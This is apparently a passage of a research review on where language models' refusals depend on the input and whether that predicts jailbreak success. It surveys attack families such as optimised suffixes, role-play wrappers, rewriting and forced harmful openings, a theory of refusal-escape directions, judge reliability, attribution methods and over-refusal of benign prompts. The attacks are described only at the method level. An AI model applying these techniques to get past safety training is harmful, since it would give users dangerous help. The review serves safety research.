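# Where language models are sensitive to harmful input, and whether this predicts jailbreak success

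## What refusal, jailbreaks and input sensitivity are

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer one as a chat assistant train it to decline some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and this behaviour is called refusal. A jailbreak is a change to a harmful request that gets the model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. Input sensitivity is how much some quantity in the model, such as the probability that its answer opens with an apology, changes when a given part of the input changes. A jailbreak that works through the prompt is an input change that makes the model less likely to refuse. If researchers knew which input changes affect refusal, they might be able to predict where a model will fail.

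Models differ widely in how easily they can be jailbroken. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a search for universal jailbreaks, reusable attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cyber attacks. Finding one cost under $300 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested, but the expert time needed to find them rose for some models. These results are for whole products, which combine refusal training with filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that read the model's reasoning. Measuring what happens inside a model requires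 its weights, so studies of input sensitivity mostly use smaller models with public weights and examine refusal training by itself.

### Tokens, embeddings, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The embedding is the initial value of a vector at that token's position, and a stack of layers then adds to the vector (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*). Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model uses the activation to score every token in its vocabulary and converts the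 scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Chat software also places the user's message inside a fixed template that marks where the message ends and the answer begins. Researchers often take measurements at the template tokens after the message, because at that point the model can attend to the whole request but has not yet generated any of its answer.

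### How training produces refusal

A base model, trained only to predict the next token, has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers then fine-tune it. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust the weights to make example answers more probable, and the examples include harmful prompts paired with refusals. In preference training, the model generates its own answers and is rewarded for those that match human preferences.

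The resulting refusals are very uniform. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when its answers were started with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore avoid most harmful answers by learning a few opening words, and Qi and colleagues argue that safety training takes this shortcut. When they compared the token probabilities of the trained and base models on harmful answers, the differences were mainly in the first few tokens. When they supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

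They attribute this to the training data. People who write example answers hardly ever begin a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In preference training, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for what it would write after one.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats the concentration on the first few output tokens as a known property of current models. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes it to the tendency of models that write one token at a time to stay consistent with what they have already written. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found a matching pattern inside one small model, OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct. The training signal from the first token of the refusals partly accounts for the model's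 refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests.

Newer training methods have made refusal less all-or-nothing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's earlier approach as training models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. This made wording matter a lot. For example, o3 fully answered a neutrally phrased question about pyrotechnics but refused a more suspicious phrasing of the same question. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead used a training reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for the answer's safety and one for its helpfulness, so a plainly unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is. A model trained this way may give a general answer and withhold the details, which a yes-or-no refusal label doesn't describe well. Refusing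 too much is also a fault, and Anthropic reports over-refusal on benign requests alongside harmless responses to harmful ones for its model Opus 5.

### Types of attack

Most of the attacks in this research belong to four families. An optimised suffix is a string of tokens that a search program adds to the end of the request and keeps changing until the model is likely to begin its answer by complying. The search usually targets only these opening words, and Qi and colleagues argue that this is enough because safety training mainly affects those words. A role-play wrapper keeps the request unchanged but surrounds it with a story or an assumed character. Rewriting changes the request through paraphrase, persuasive framing or translation. A second model often does the rewriting and revises it after each failure. In a forced opening, the attacker writes the first words of the answer, where the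 software allows it, and the model continues from there.

Different types of jailbreak need different measurements. Suffixes and wrappers add tokens but can leave the harmful words unchanged, so a researcher can compare the model's response to those words with and without the addition. Rewriting may remove the harmful words, in which case the researcher can only compare how the model responds to the same meaning in different words.

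### Gradients, Jacobians, projections and AUROC

The gradient is the list of rates at which a model's output changes with each input. For example, if a toy model multiplies two inputs, a = 2 and b = 3, its output is 6 and its gradient is (3, 2). Raising a by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, and raising b by 0.01 raises it by 0.02. These rates hold only near this point. At a = 2 and b = 10, the gradient is (10, 2). In a language model, the inputs are the many numbers in the embeddings, and the output might be the log-probability of a refusal. If the gradient at a word's embedding is large, small changes to that embedding can change the log-probability a lot. But real prompts consist of whole tokens, so they can't be changed by such small amounts. Researchers therefore also delete or replace words and measure the change in output directly.

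A Jacobian covers several outputs at once. If the toy model also outputs the sum of a and b, which is 5, the Jacobian has two rows, (3, 2) for the product and (1, 1) for the sum. If a rises by 0.01 and b falls by 0.015, the Jacobian predicts a change of 0.03 − 0.03 = 0 in the product and 0.01 − 0.015 = −0.005 in the sum. The product actually becomes 5.99985, so it is unchanged only "to first order", meaning that the leftover change shrinks much faster than the step does.

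If the product stood for the model's representation of harm and the sum for its readiness to refuse, the step would weaken refusal without changing the representation of harm. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) studies whether real models allow such steps, using the Jacobian of a later activation with respect to the input embeddings. The paper assumes that near any harmful input there is a subspace, spanned by a set of independent directions, to which the model's representation of harm is sensitive, and that small changes at right angles to this subspace don't affect that representation.

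An activation's projection on a direction is a number that measures how far the activation extends along that direction. If the direction has length 1, the projection is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For example, the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 on the direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 2 times the direction erases it from the activation, leaving (0.8, −0.6), which has a projection of zero.

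AUROC measures how well a score ranks cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two successful attacks (the positives) score 0.9 and 0.4, and two failed attacks (the negatives) score 0.6 and 0.4. Of the four possible pairs, the successful attack scores higher in two, lower in one and the same in one, so the AUROC is 2.5 out of 4, or 0.625. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a value of 0.2 means failed attacks usually score higher than successful ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show whether a particular cut-off would make a good filter.

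### Intent, recognition and outcome

A request has harmful intent if what it asks for would cause harm, regardless of any jailbreak wrapper around it or which model receives it.

Harm recognition is an internal signal by which a model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. It is easily confused with refusal because the two normally occur together, but *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that they correspond to different directions in the model's activations. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without reversing its judgement that the instruction is harmless. A model could therefore recognize that a request is harmful and still answer it. *HARC* (2026) bases a training method on the same separation.

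Whether an attack succeeds depends on the model, how it generates text and the judge of the answer. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, gave the same 100 wrapped harmful prompts to three models. A Llama model produced harmful answers to 27% of them, a Qwen model to 10% and a Mistral model to 70%. But Mistral answered 68% of the requests without a wrapper. Wrapping made 14 requests succeed that had failed and 12 fail that had succeeded, so it raised Mistral's rate by only two percentage points.

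These distinctions raise two questions. The first is where refusal depends on the input, in terms of words, activations or rates of change. The second is whether that dependence predicts which jailbreaks will succeed and which models are vulnerable. Answering the first does not guarantee an answer to the second, because a score can separate harmful from harmless requests well and still, as Luo and colleagues found, rank successful attacks below failed ones.

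### What counts as success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a specified judge counts as having produced a harmful answer, so it depends heavily on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on 50 harmful requests against each of three small models, or 150 cases per attack, and applied three judging procedures. Keyword matching counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier gives each answer a risk score. In the third procedure, a Qwen3 model follows a written rubric that gives refusals a zero and scores other answers by how specific and convincing they are.

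| Type of attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Optimised suffix (gradient search) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation into low-resource languages, those with little text available for training, ranks first of the eight under keyword matching and last under the rubric. The attack could try four languages for each request, and keyword matching counted a success if even one answer lacked a refusal phrase. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 answers that a scoring model had selected from Vicuna, one of the three models, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The 96.0% therefore mostly reflects the absence of refusal phrases.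 The 2.7% is closer to what people mean by a successful attack, but it is unverified because nobody checked the rubric judge against human labels in this setting. The classifier counts far more successes than the rubric for translation but none for the fictional scenario, so it is not consistently stricter or laxer.

Some judges agree well with people. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The best, which breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions, matched the human label 92.3% of the time on one set and 95.2% on the other. On the second set, which contained no refusals, a judge that gives one overall verdict was 85.5% accurate. Calling every answer a failure would have been 78% accurate, because humans had labelled only 73 of the 330 answers as successes. About a third of the answers that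 this judge counted as successes were failures according to the human labels, and each such error inflates the attack success rate.

Measured success also depends on the number of tries, because many studies count a request as a success if any one of several answers passes. If each try has an independent 1% chance, 90 tries give a chance of 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%, though the attack is no better. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 50 requests with no attack, 100 times each. Single tries had produced no successes under any judge. With 100 tries, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier, 50% by the rubric and about 42% by an informal reading by hand. The number of tries can also change which attack ranks higher. On Vicuna, the success rate under the original settings was 64% for rewriting and 32% for the fictional scenario. When both were allowed up to five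 candidate answers per request, it was 16% for rewriting and 66% for the fictional scenario, although that change also cut the number of separate searches that rewriting could run.

Any test of whether an internal measurement predicts jailbreak success depends on these labels. Luo and colleagues gave Llama 100 wrapped prompts. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled 27 of the answers harmful, while a Qwen3 model applying a rubric labeled 14 harmful, all of them among the 27. The two judges therefore disagreed on 13 answers, nearly half of the successes that a measurement would have to predict under Llama Guard 3's labels.

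## Theory: can refusal change while the harmful request stays the same?

To be useful to an attacker, a jailbreak has to change the model's behaviour without much changing its interpretation of the request. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues published a mathematical account of how this can happen. They treat refusal as depending partly on the model's recognition of harm and partly on other features of the input. Their theory centres on the refusal-escape direction, a small input change that moves the model towards answering while leaving its recognition of harm unchanged, to first order. The theory doesn't cover every jailbreak, since *HARC* reports that some attacks suppress the harm signal itself.

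### From a refused prompt to an answered one

Chen and colleagues represent a harmful prompt and its jailbreak version as matrices of embeddings, with one row per token, and pad the matrices to the same size. They then draw a continuous path between the two. Most points on the path don't correspond to any text, but a model can process them just as it processes real prompts.

The theory tracks the model's behaviour along the path using a direction Y in the space of final activations that separates answering from refusing. The projection of the final activation on Y is the answer-versus-refusal signal. The changes in this signal over each small step of the path add up to the difference between its values at the two ends. The jailbreak succeeds if this total is large enough to take the model from refusing to answering. The theory also allows several such directions, but one is enough to follow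 the argument.

The harm-sensitive subspace, U, contains the directions in which an input's harmful meaning changes. U can differ from one input to the next because the model is highly nonlinear, so a path that preserves the harmful meaning has to move at right angles to the local U at every point.

The remaining ingredient is the gradient of the signal with respect to the input. This is JᵀY, the Jacobian with its rows and columns swapped, applied to Y. It points the way the input should move to raise the signal fastest. The refusal-escape direction R is this gradient minus its part in U:

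R = JᵀY − (the part of JᵀY that lies in U)

R is at right angles to U, so a step along R preserves the model's reading of the harm. Chen and colleagues also prove that, among steps that preserve this reading, only those with a component along R change the signal to first order. If R were zero at every harmful input, no small change could move the model towards answering without also changing its reading of the harm. They regard this as the ideal for safety training, because refusal would then depend on harm alone.

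### A worked example

Suppose a model reads only two features of a request, its harm h and its style s, and computes the signal y = 1 − 2h + 1.5s. It answers if y is positive and refuses if y is negative. A harmful request in a plain style has h = 1 and s = 0, so y = −1 and the model refuses.

The gradient of y is (−2, 1.5). If the model's reading of harm depends only on h, then U is the h axis, and removing the gradient's component along U leaves R = (0, 1.5). Raising s by 0.8 increases y from −1 to 0.2, so the model answers although h is still 1. Any increase in s above two thirds would be enough. If the coefficient of s were zero, R would also be zero, and changing the style would not affect y.

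U can combine several features. Suppose the model's reading of harm is h + 0.5s, so style makes a request look slightly more harmful. U is then the line through (1, 0.5), and removing that part of the gradient leaves R = (−1, 2). Moving by 0.3R gives h = 0.7 and s = 0.6. The reading of harm is still 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, but y rises to 0.5. The milder request and the more suspicious style cancel out in the reading of harm, but both push the model towards answering.

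A refusal-escape direction keeps the reading of harm constant only to first order, so a large change along it can still alter the reading. If the reading were h − 0.5s², its slope with respect to s would be zero at s = 0, and the refusal-escape direction there would again be (0, 1.5). But raising s by 0.8 would lower the reading from 1 to 0.68. The theory therefore recalculates U at every point on the path, because a direction calculated at the original prompt may not keep the reading constant all the way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real harm recognition may depend on structure that no first-order description captures.

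Local gradients can also mislead if refusing and complying are separate basins, meaning regions where the rest of the network tends to correct small disturbances. Small steps may then have little effect until an input crosses the edge of its basin, and a gradient measured inside the basin wouldn't show how far away that edge is. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) found that in Llama 3 8B Instruct, many activations in the answer to a benign request lie in one basin, with a second, shallower basin in the refusal direction.

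### Grammatical form as a real case

Grammar behaves much like the style axis in the example. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) changed 100 harmful requests from commands into seven other grammatical forms, such as conditionals and past-tense questions. They sampled ten answers to each prompt from each of 16 models and counted a prompt as successful if a classifier judged at least one answer both compliant and harmful. The conditional form had the highest success rate in every model, exceeding that of commands by between 15 percentage points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 (Apertus 8B).

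They then tested whether the models still recognized the harm. Their probe compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and for benign commands. It was about 70% accurate on both held-out commands and the other grammatical forms. This suggests that changing the grammar doesn't generally cause a large drop in recognition. But a probe that misclassifies three prompts in ten is too inaccurate to show that recognition stayed the same for the requests the models failed to refuse.

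To find what had changed, Klerings and colleagues calculated how the projection on the refusal direction responds to activations in the first few layers of Gemma-2 2B, a gradient much like JᵀY. They compared this gradient with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many learned directions, each meant to stand for one concept. One feature that promoted refusal was labelled as relating to imperative verb forms. Strengthening it made the model refuse all 97 harmful requests that it had answered in the seven other forms, while strengthening randomly chosen features produced refusals 18% of the time on average.

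Weakening the feature had much less effect. The model then answered 23 of 100 commands it had previously refused, and only 8 of those answers were harmful. Strengthening the feature also worked less well on benign requests that sounded harmful, turning between 49% and 66% of answers into refusals. Klerings and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a combination of harm and grammatical form, so that each matters more when the other is present. The general theory can represent this because it lets the gradient change from one input to another, but a simple sum like the one in the worked example can't.

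### How the network produces the direction

To trace where R comes from, Chen and colleagues push U forward through the layers to find how activations change when harm changes. They also pull Y backward to find which activation changes affect the answer. At each layer, they split the pulled-back direction into a part inside the pushed-forward U and a part outside it.

Suppose we add a middle layer to the worked example that computes a = h + 0.5s and b = s, and the signal is y = 1 − 2a + 2.5b. Substituting for a and b gives the earlier formula, 1 − 2h + 1.5s. Changing h alone affects only a, so the pushed-forward U is the a axis. The signal also depends on b, with weight 2.5, and this dependence lies outside the a axis. This is the terminal source, a route by which style affects the answer without going through the harm-related part of the final activation.

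The signal also depends on a, with weight −2, and a depends partly on style. Through a, the signal changes by −2 per unit of h, as it should, and by −2 × 0.5 = −1 per unit of s. The −1 is a leakage source, because style affects the answer through the part of the activation that carries harm. The terminal and leakage sources add up to 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, the refusal-escape direction found earlier. If the weight on b had been 1, the two sources would have cancelled, and R would have been zero even though neither source was.

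In a real model, leakage can arise in attention, the feed-forward networks, the normalization steps that rescale activations, and the residual connections that add each component's output to its input. Their contributions and the terminal source add up exactly to R. This follows from the chain rule of calculus for any choice of U and Y, so an exact sum is not evidence that a particular U captures harm recognition.

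### Can training remove it?

Training can't set every source to zero at will. The terminal source, for instance, is zero only if Y lies entirely inside the pushed-forward U, which depends on the whole network. Chen and colleagues show that normalization and residual connections must meet similar conditions. If a condition fails, the corresponding source is nonzero at almost every input in the region, meaning that its zeros contain no open subset of the region. The attention and feed-forward components therefore have to satisfy the conditions or cancel the sources, while also producing good answers to benign requests.

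The paper's main theorem gives a condition under which no setting of the weights can both remove R exactly and preserve benign behaviour. It represents the computation of the attention and feed-forward components as a function of the input. Removing R exactly requires this function to equal one target throughout a harmful region, and preserving benign behaviour requires it to equal another throughout a benign region. The two requirements conflict if the targets are different functions.

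The proof uses a property of real-analytic functions, which are functions that equal a power series near each point. If two such functions agree on an open patch of a connected region, they agree on the whole region. For example, an analytic function that equals 0 for every x between 0 and 1 must equal 0 everywhere, so it cannot equal x between 2 and 3. Similarly, a model that matches the harmful-region target exactly must also follow that target in the benign region.

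The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The subspace U exists and varies analytically with the input, even across the benign region, where it is less clear what a subspace for reading harm would represent.
- The harmful and benign regions both lie in one connected region where the network's operations are analytic. In a network whose activation functions have sharp corners, or one that sends different inputs to different sub-networks, this means a region where the pattern of switching stays fixed.
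- The two targets really are different functions. Chen and colleagues think this very likely but don't prove it for any actual model, and they don't calculate either target.
- Both requirements hold exactly.

The last assumption most limits what the result means in practice. An analytic function can't equal exactly 0 between 0 and 1 and exactly x between 2 and 3, but it can come very close. For example, x / (1 + e^(−20(x − 1.5))) is analytic and stays within 0.0001 of those values on both intervals. A model might likewise make R too small to matter at harmful inputs while barely changing its benign answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the side effects of partial suppression to later work.

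A training experiment by Klerings and colleagues gives some idea of that drawback, although it measured behaviour, not R. They fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on a general instruction dataset in which 1% of the examples taught refusal. These refusal examples were all commands in one version and took varied grammatical forms in another. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded at least once in ten tries.

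| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Declarative | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |

Training on varied examples removed most of refusal's dependence on grammar and hardly changed scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. But harmful commands, which had never succeeded before, now succeeded 23% of the time. Klerings and colleagues suggest this happened because the model saw fewer refusals of commands while most of its ordinary training examples were still commands. That would make the cause a shortage of data rather than a mathematical conflict. The four tests don't measure refusal of harmless requests, so the model could also have become more likely to refuse those.

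*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a related impossibility result for defences outside the model, in this case programs that rewrite each prompt before the model receives it. If the space of prompts is connected, no continuous program can both leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every output safe. For example, suppose that each prompt is a number on a line, that this number is its risk score, and that only scores below 1 are safe. The program leaves every number below 1 unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave 1 unchanged, and 1 isn't safe. A further theorem shows that if risk rises steeply enough beyond such a point, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe.

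This result is also weaker if the requirements only have to hold approximately. If the program may change the scores of safe prompts by up to 0.05, a continuous program could bring every prompt's score below 1, and the theorem only guarantees that some prompt ends up with a score of at least 0.95. Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a proof-verification program. They state that the result doesn't rule out safety through training or through classifiers that block prompts outright. So neither theorem shows that a well-trained model must remain easy to jailbreak.

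### The test on five models

Chen and colleagues looked for refusal-escape directions in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B. They used five attacks. Three keep the harmful request and add text: an optimised suffix, a wrapper improved by a genetic algorithm, and a wrapper made by altering known templates. In the other two, a language model rewrites the request, either by searching through a tree of candidates or by embedding it in a plausible scenario. For each model and attack, they collected 100 pairs of a refused harmful prompt and a jailbreak version that the model answered, or 2,500 pairs in all.

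They chose a specific Y, U and path for each pair. For Y, they took the difference between the model's next-token scores after the jailbreak and after the original prompt, and converted it into a direction in the final activation. For U, they used the gradient of the resulting signal at the original prompt, assuming that the model's response to a plain harmful request depends mainly on how harmful the request is. For the path, they lined up the words the two prompts share, filled the gaps with placeholders whose embeddings are all zeros, and moved in a straight line from one prompt to the other.

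At the original prompt, the gradient lies entirely in U, so R is zero by construction. The individual sources are nonzero there, but they cancel. Adding the placeholders broke the cancellation, and R rose well above zero. Every kind of source contributed to this increase, and the terminal source was the most prominent and stable. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the link from harm recognition to refusal is fairly robust, while other routes to the answer remain open.

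They then examined four points on the stretch of each path where the signal was rising. At each point, they divided the change in signal that came through R by the total change. The ratio was close to 1 for all models and attacks, so R accounted for nearly all of the local shift towards answering. Of the sources, the terminal source pushed towards answering most consistently.

The models differed in how far along the path the first successful jailbreak came. Many came within the first 5% for the two Qwen models, while they typically came between 20% and 60% for the Llama and Gemma models. The optimised suffix gave more scattered results than the other attacks, which may mean it depends more on the complete string being present.

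### What the test can and can't show

The choice of U largely determines the main result. In the worked example, the same procedure would set U to the line through the whole gradient (−2, 1.5), including the style component, so R would be zero. Suppose an attack adds a token whose effect on the signal is 0.7. The gradient becomes (−2, 1.5, 0.7), but U has a zero in the new position, so R = (0, 0, 0.7). The procedure therefore counts style, the model's actual weakness, as part of harm recognition, and it counts the new token as an escape route whether or not the token changes how the model recognizes the harm.

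This nearly guarantees a ratio of 1 for the three attacks that keep the request. The original words are the same at both ends of the path, so the path moves only in the added positions, where U is zero. R therefore accounts for all the change, apart from small effects where added text alters how the request splits into tokens. A failed attack or a harmless sentence added to the prompt would give the same ratio. The two rewriting attacks are a better test because they also change positions where U isn't zero. But U is a single fixed line in a space with thousands of dimensions per token, and any part of harm recognition that it misses counts as escape.

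Evidence on the assumption behind U is mixed. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on harmful and benign prompts, with and without alarming words, using 120 prompts of each kind. The model refused every harmful prompt, with or without alarming words, but it also refused 59% of benign prompts with alarming words. In a regression, harm had a coefficient of 5.12 and alarming words 2.20. Harm therefore mattered more in this small model, as the assumption requires, but the gradient at a plain prompt probably includes some sensitivity to wording. The work on grammatical form also suggests this, since its models responded to how a request was phrased even without an added wrapper.

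The terminal source may also be prominent partly because U is one-dimensional. This source is the part of Y outside the pushed-forward U, and a single line usually contains little of Y, so the source may make up much of the whole gradient. In that case, it would tend to push towards answering simply because the sampled points come from where the signal is rising.

The choice of Y has a similar problem. If Y is built from the difference between any two prompts' scores, the difference between their final activations has a positive projection on Y whenever the scores differ. A rise in the signal from one end to the other therefore doesn't distinguish a jailbreak from a harmless rewording.

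Chen and colleagues say these choices put the theory into practice in a controlled way, without relying on separately trained probes that have their own uncertainties. They recommend that later studies derive U and Y from independent data, such as contrasts between harmful and benign prompts.

The labels are also limited, because the study uses Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B to judge whether an answer is a refusal and counts any non-refusal as a successful jailbreak. Even an irrelevant or garbled answer could count as a success. This matters most for points partway along the path, which are unlike anything in the models' training data. The paper also doesn't report whether the models still refused the original prompts once placeholders were added, so some of the early successes on the Qwen models could come from the placeholders.

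Chen and colleagues interpret those early successes, and the larger contributions measured in the Qwen models, as a sign that these models are more vulnerable to small changes. The study has no comparison that would confirm this. It includes 100 successes for every model and attack, regardless of how many attempts they took. Embeddings and activations can also differ in scale between models, which affects the raw size of R.

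Because all the pairs are successes, the study can't show whether a large R makes a jailbreak more likely. Testing that would require calculating R for prompts before attacking them, then comparing the attacks that worked with those that failed. Chen and colleagues list the comparison with failed attacks as future work, along with using benign rewordings as a control and suppressing R to see if jailbreaks become rarer. As of early December 2026, no published follow-up appears to have run these tests.

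## Gradient and deletion tests on the words of a prompt

Chen and colleagues' theory treats a whole prompt as one point in embedding space. A simpler approach is to score each word by how much it contributed to the refusal. Researchers mostly calculate these scores from the plain gradient, from integrated gradients, or by deleting words and running the model again. For the same prompt, these methods can give the highest scores to completely different words.

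### The plain gradient and saturation

Every method needs a single output number to explain, such as the probability of refusal. The plain gradient gives that number's rate of change with respect to each of the hundreds or thousands of entries in a word's embedding. Researchers reduce these rates to one score per word, for example by multiplying each rate by the matching entry and adding the results. This method takes the least compute, because one forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to score every word.

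The main weakness of the plain gradient is saturation. Suppose a prompt contains one alarming word, and x scales that word's embedding, so that x = 1 is the word as written and x = 0 removes it. Suppose also that the probability of refusal is sigmoid(−2 + 12x), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Removing the word lowers this probability from 0.99995 to 0.12, but the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.0005, which makes the word look irrelevant. The curve is steepest near x = 0.17 and almost flat by x = 1. The plain gradient is therefore least informative about the refusals with the highest probability. Saturation also affects methods that use gradients to choose which activations to patch.

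The choice of output can make this better or worse. If the researcher explains the log-odds of refusal, log(p / (1 − p)), the output in the example is −2 + 12x, and its gradient is 12 everywhere. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar score, the log-probability of a preferred reply minus that of a dispreferred one. In a study of refusal, the two replies could be an apology and a compliant opening. Such a score avoids the flattening caused by converting scores into probabilities, but earlier layers can still saturate.

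### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the real one. Each entry of the input receives the score

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the output, x is the real input and x′ is the baseline. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. A word's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding's entries. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every embedding is zero. In the example, the line runs from x = 0 to x = 1, and the word's score is 0.99995 − 0.11920, or about 0.88. Removing the word lowers the probability by the same amount.

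The scores of all the entries add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, the sum is approximate because programs replace the integral with an average over a number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring it within 5%. In the example, 20 equally spaced points give 0.85, but five give 0.72. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues used five in their tests on language models, which may be enough to rank words. When they checked the ranking on questions about truthfulness, removing the words with the most negative scores increased the model's preference for the better reply, and removing those with the most positive scores reduced it.

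Integrated gradients depend on the baseline and the path. A baseline of zeros is not text, and neither are nearly all the points on the straight line from it to the prompt, so the average includes gradients at inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight line by arguing that no other single path always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves four replacements, each with its own list of required properties. Such proofs narrow the choice of method, but they can't show whether the words with the highest scores are the ones that made a model refuse.

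### Deletion and Shapley values

A deletion test removes a word, or replaces it with a neutral token, and measures the change in output. It needs one extra run per word and does not rely on gradients. It can miss a word's importance if another word has the same effect. Suppose a prompt has two alarming words and the probability of refusal is sigmoid(−2 + 12x₁ + 12x₂), where each x is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is deleted. Deleting either word alone leaves the probability at 0.99995, so neither appears to matter. Deleting both lowers it to 0.12.

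SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value from game theory, handles such cases by estimating a word's average effect over many combinations of present and absent words. The table gives the score of each alarming word in the two examples.

| Method | Only one alarming word | Two, either of which is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.0005 | below 0.00001 |
| Deletion | 0.88 | 0.00005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.44 |
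| Shapley value | 0.88 | 0.44 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, where the first input rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the straight line from the starting values to the final ones. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have risen. Neither answer is wrong, because the two methods average over different changes to the inputs.

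Deletion has another problem in studies of refusal. If a researcher deletes the name of a weapon, the request may become harmless, and the model should then answer it. A large drop in refusal could mean that the model correctly distinguished the harmful request from the harmless one, or that it tends to refuse whenever the word appears. To tell these apart, researchers need harmless prompts that contain the word.

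### Words that trigger needless refusals

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, built a test set of this kind. It has 340 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about a knockout punch in boxing, and 240 unsafe prompts for comparison. Language models drafted the prompts, and people filtered and corrected them. Each prompt is labeled with the words that might cause a refusal. Four models refused between 4% and 27% of the safe prompts, counting partial refusals.

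The researchers then applied three attribution methods to Llama-3.1-8B and compared the words each one highlighted with the labelled words. SHAP had an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients 0.76 and feature ablation, which masks one token at a time, 0.71. These figures measure agreement with labels of the words people expected to matter. A method that highlighted violent words would also score well, even if the model was reacting to something else, such as the grammatical form that Klerings and colleagues found to affect refusal. So the ranking doesn't establish that SHAP is best at finding what the model reacts to.

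A second experiment came closer to a causal test. Yuan, Nie and colleagues used SHAP to identify trigger words and then tried to reduce their influence. One technique, attention steering, lowered the model's attention to those words and slightly suppressed related output scores. Another used a language model to rephrase the prompt without the trigger words. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model answered.

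| Model | Safe prompts: original | Steering | Rephrasing | Unsafe prompts: original | Steering | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 94.0 | 96.8 | 97.9 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 86.8 | 96.4 | 97.5 | 28.5 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
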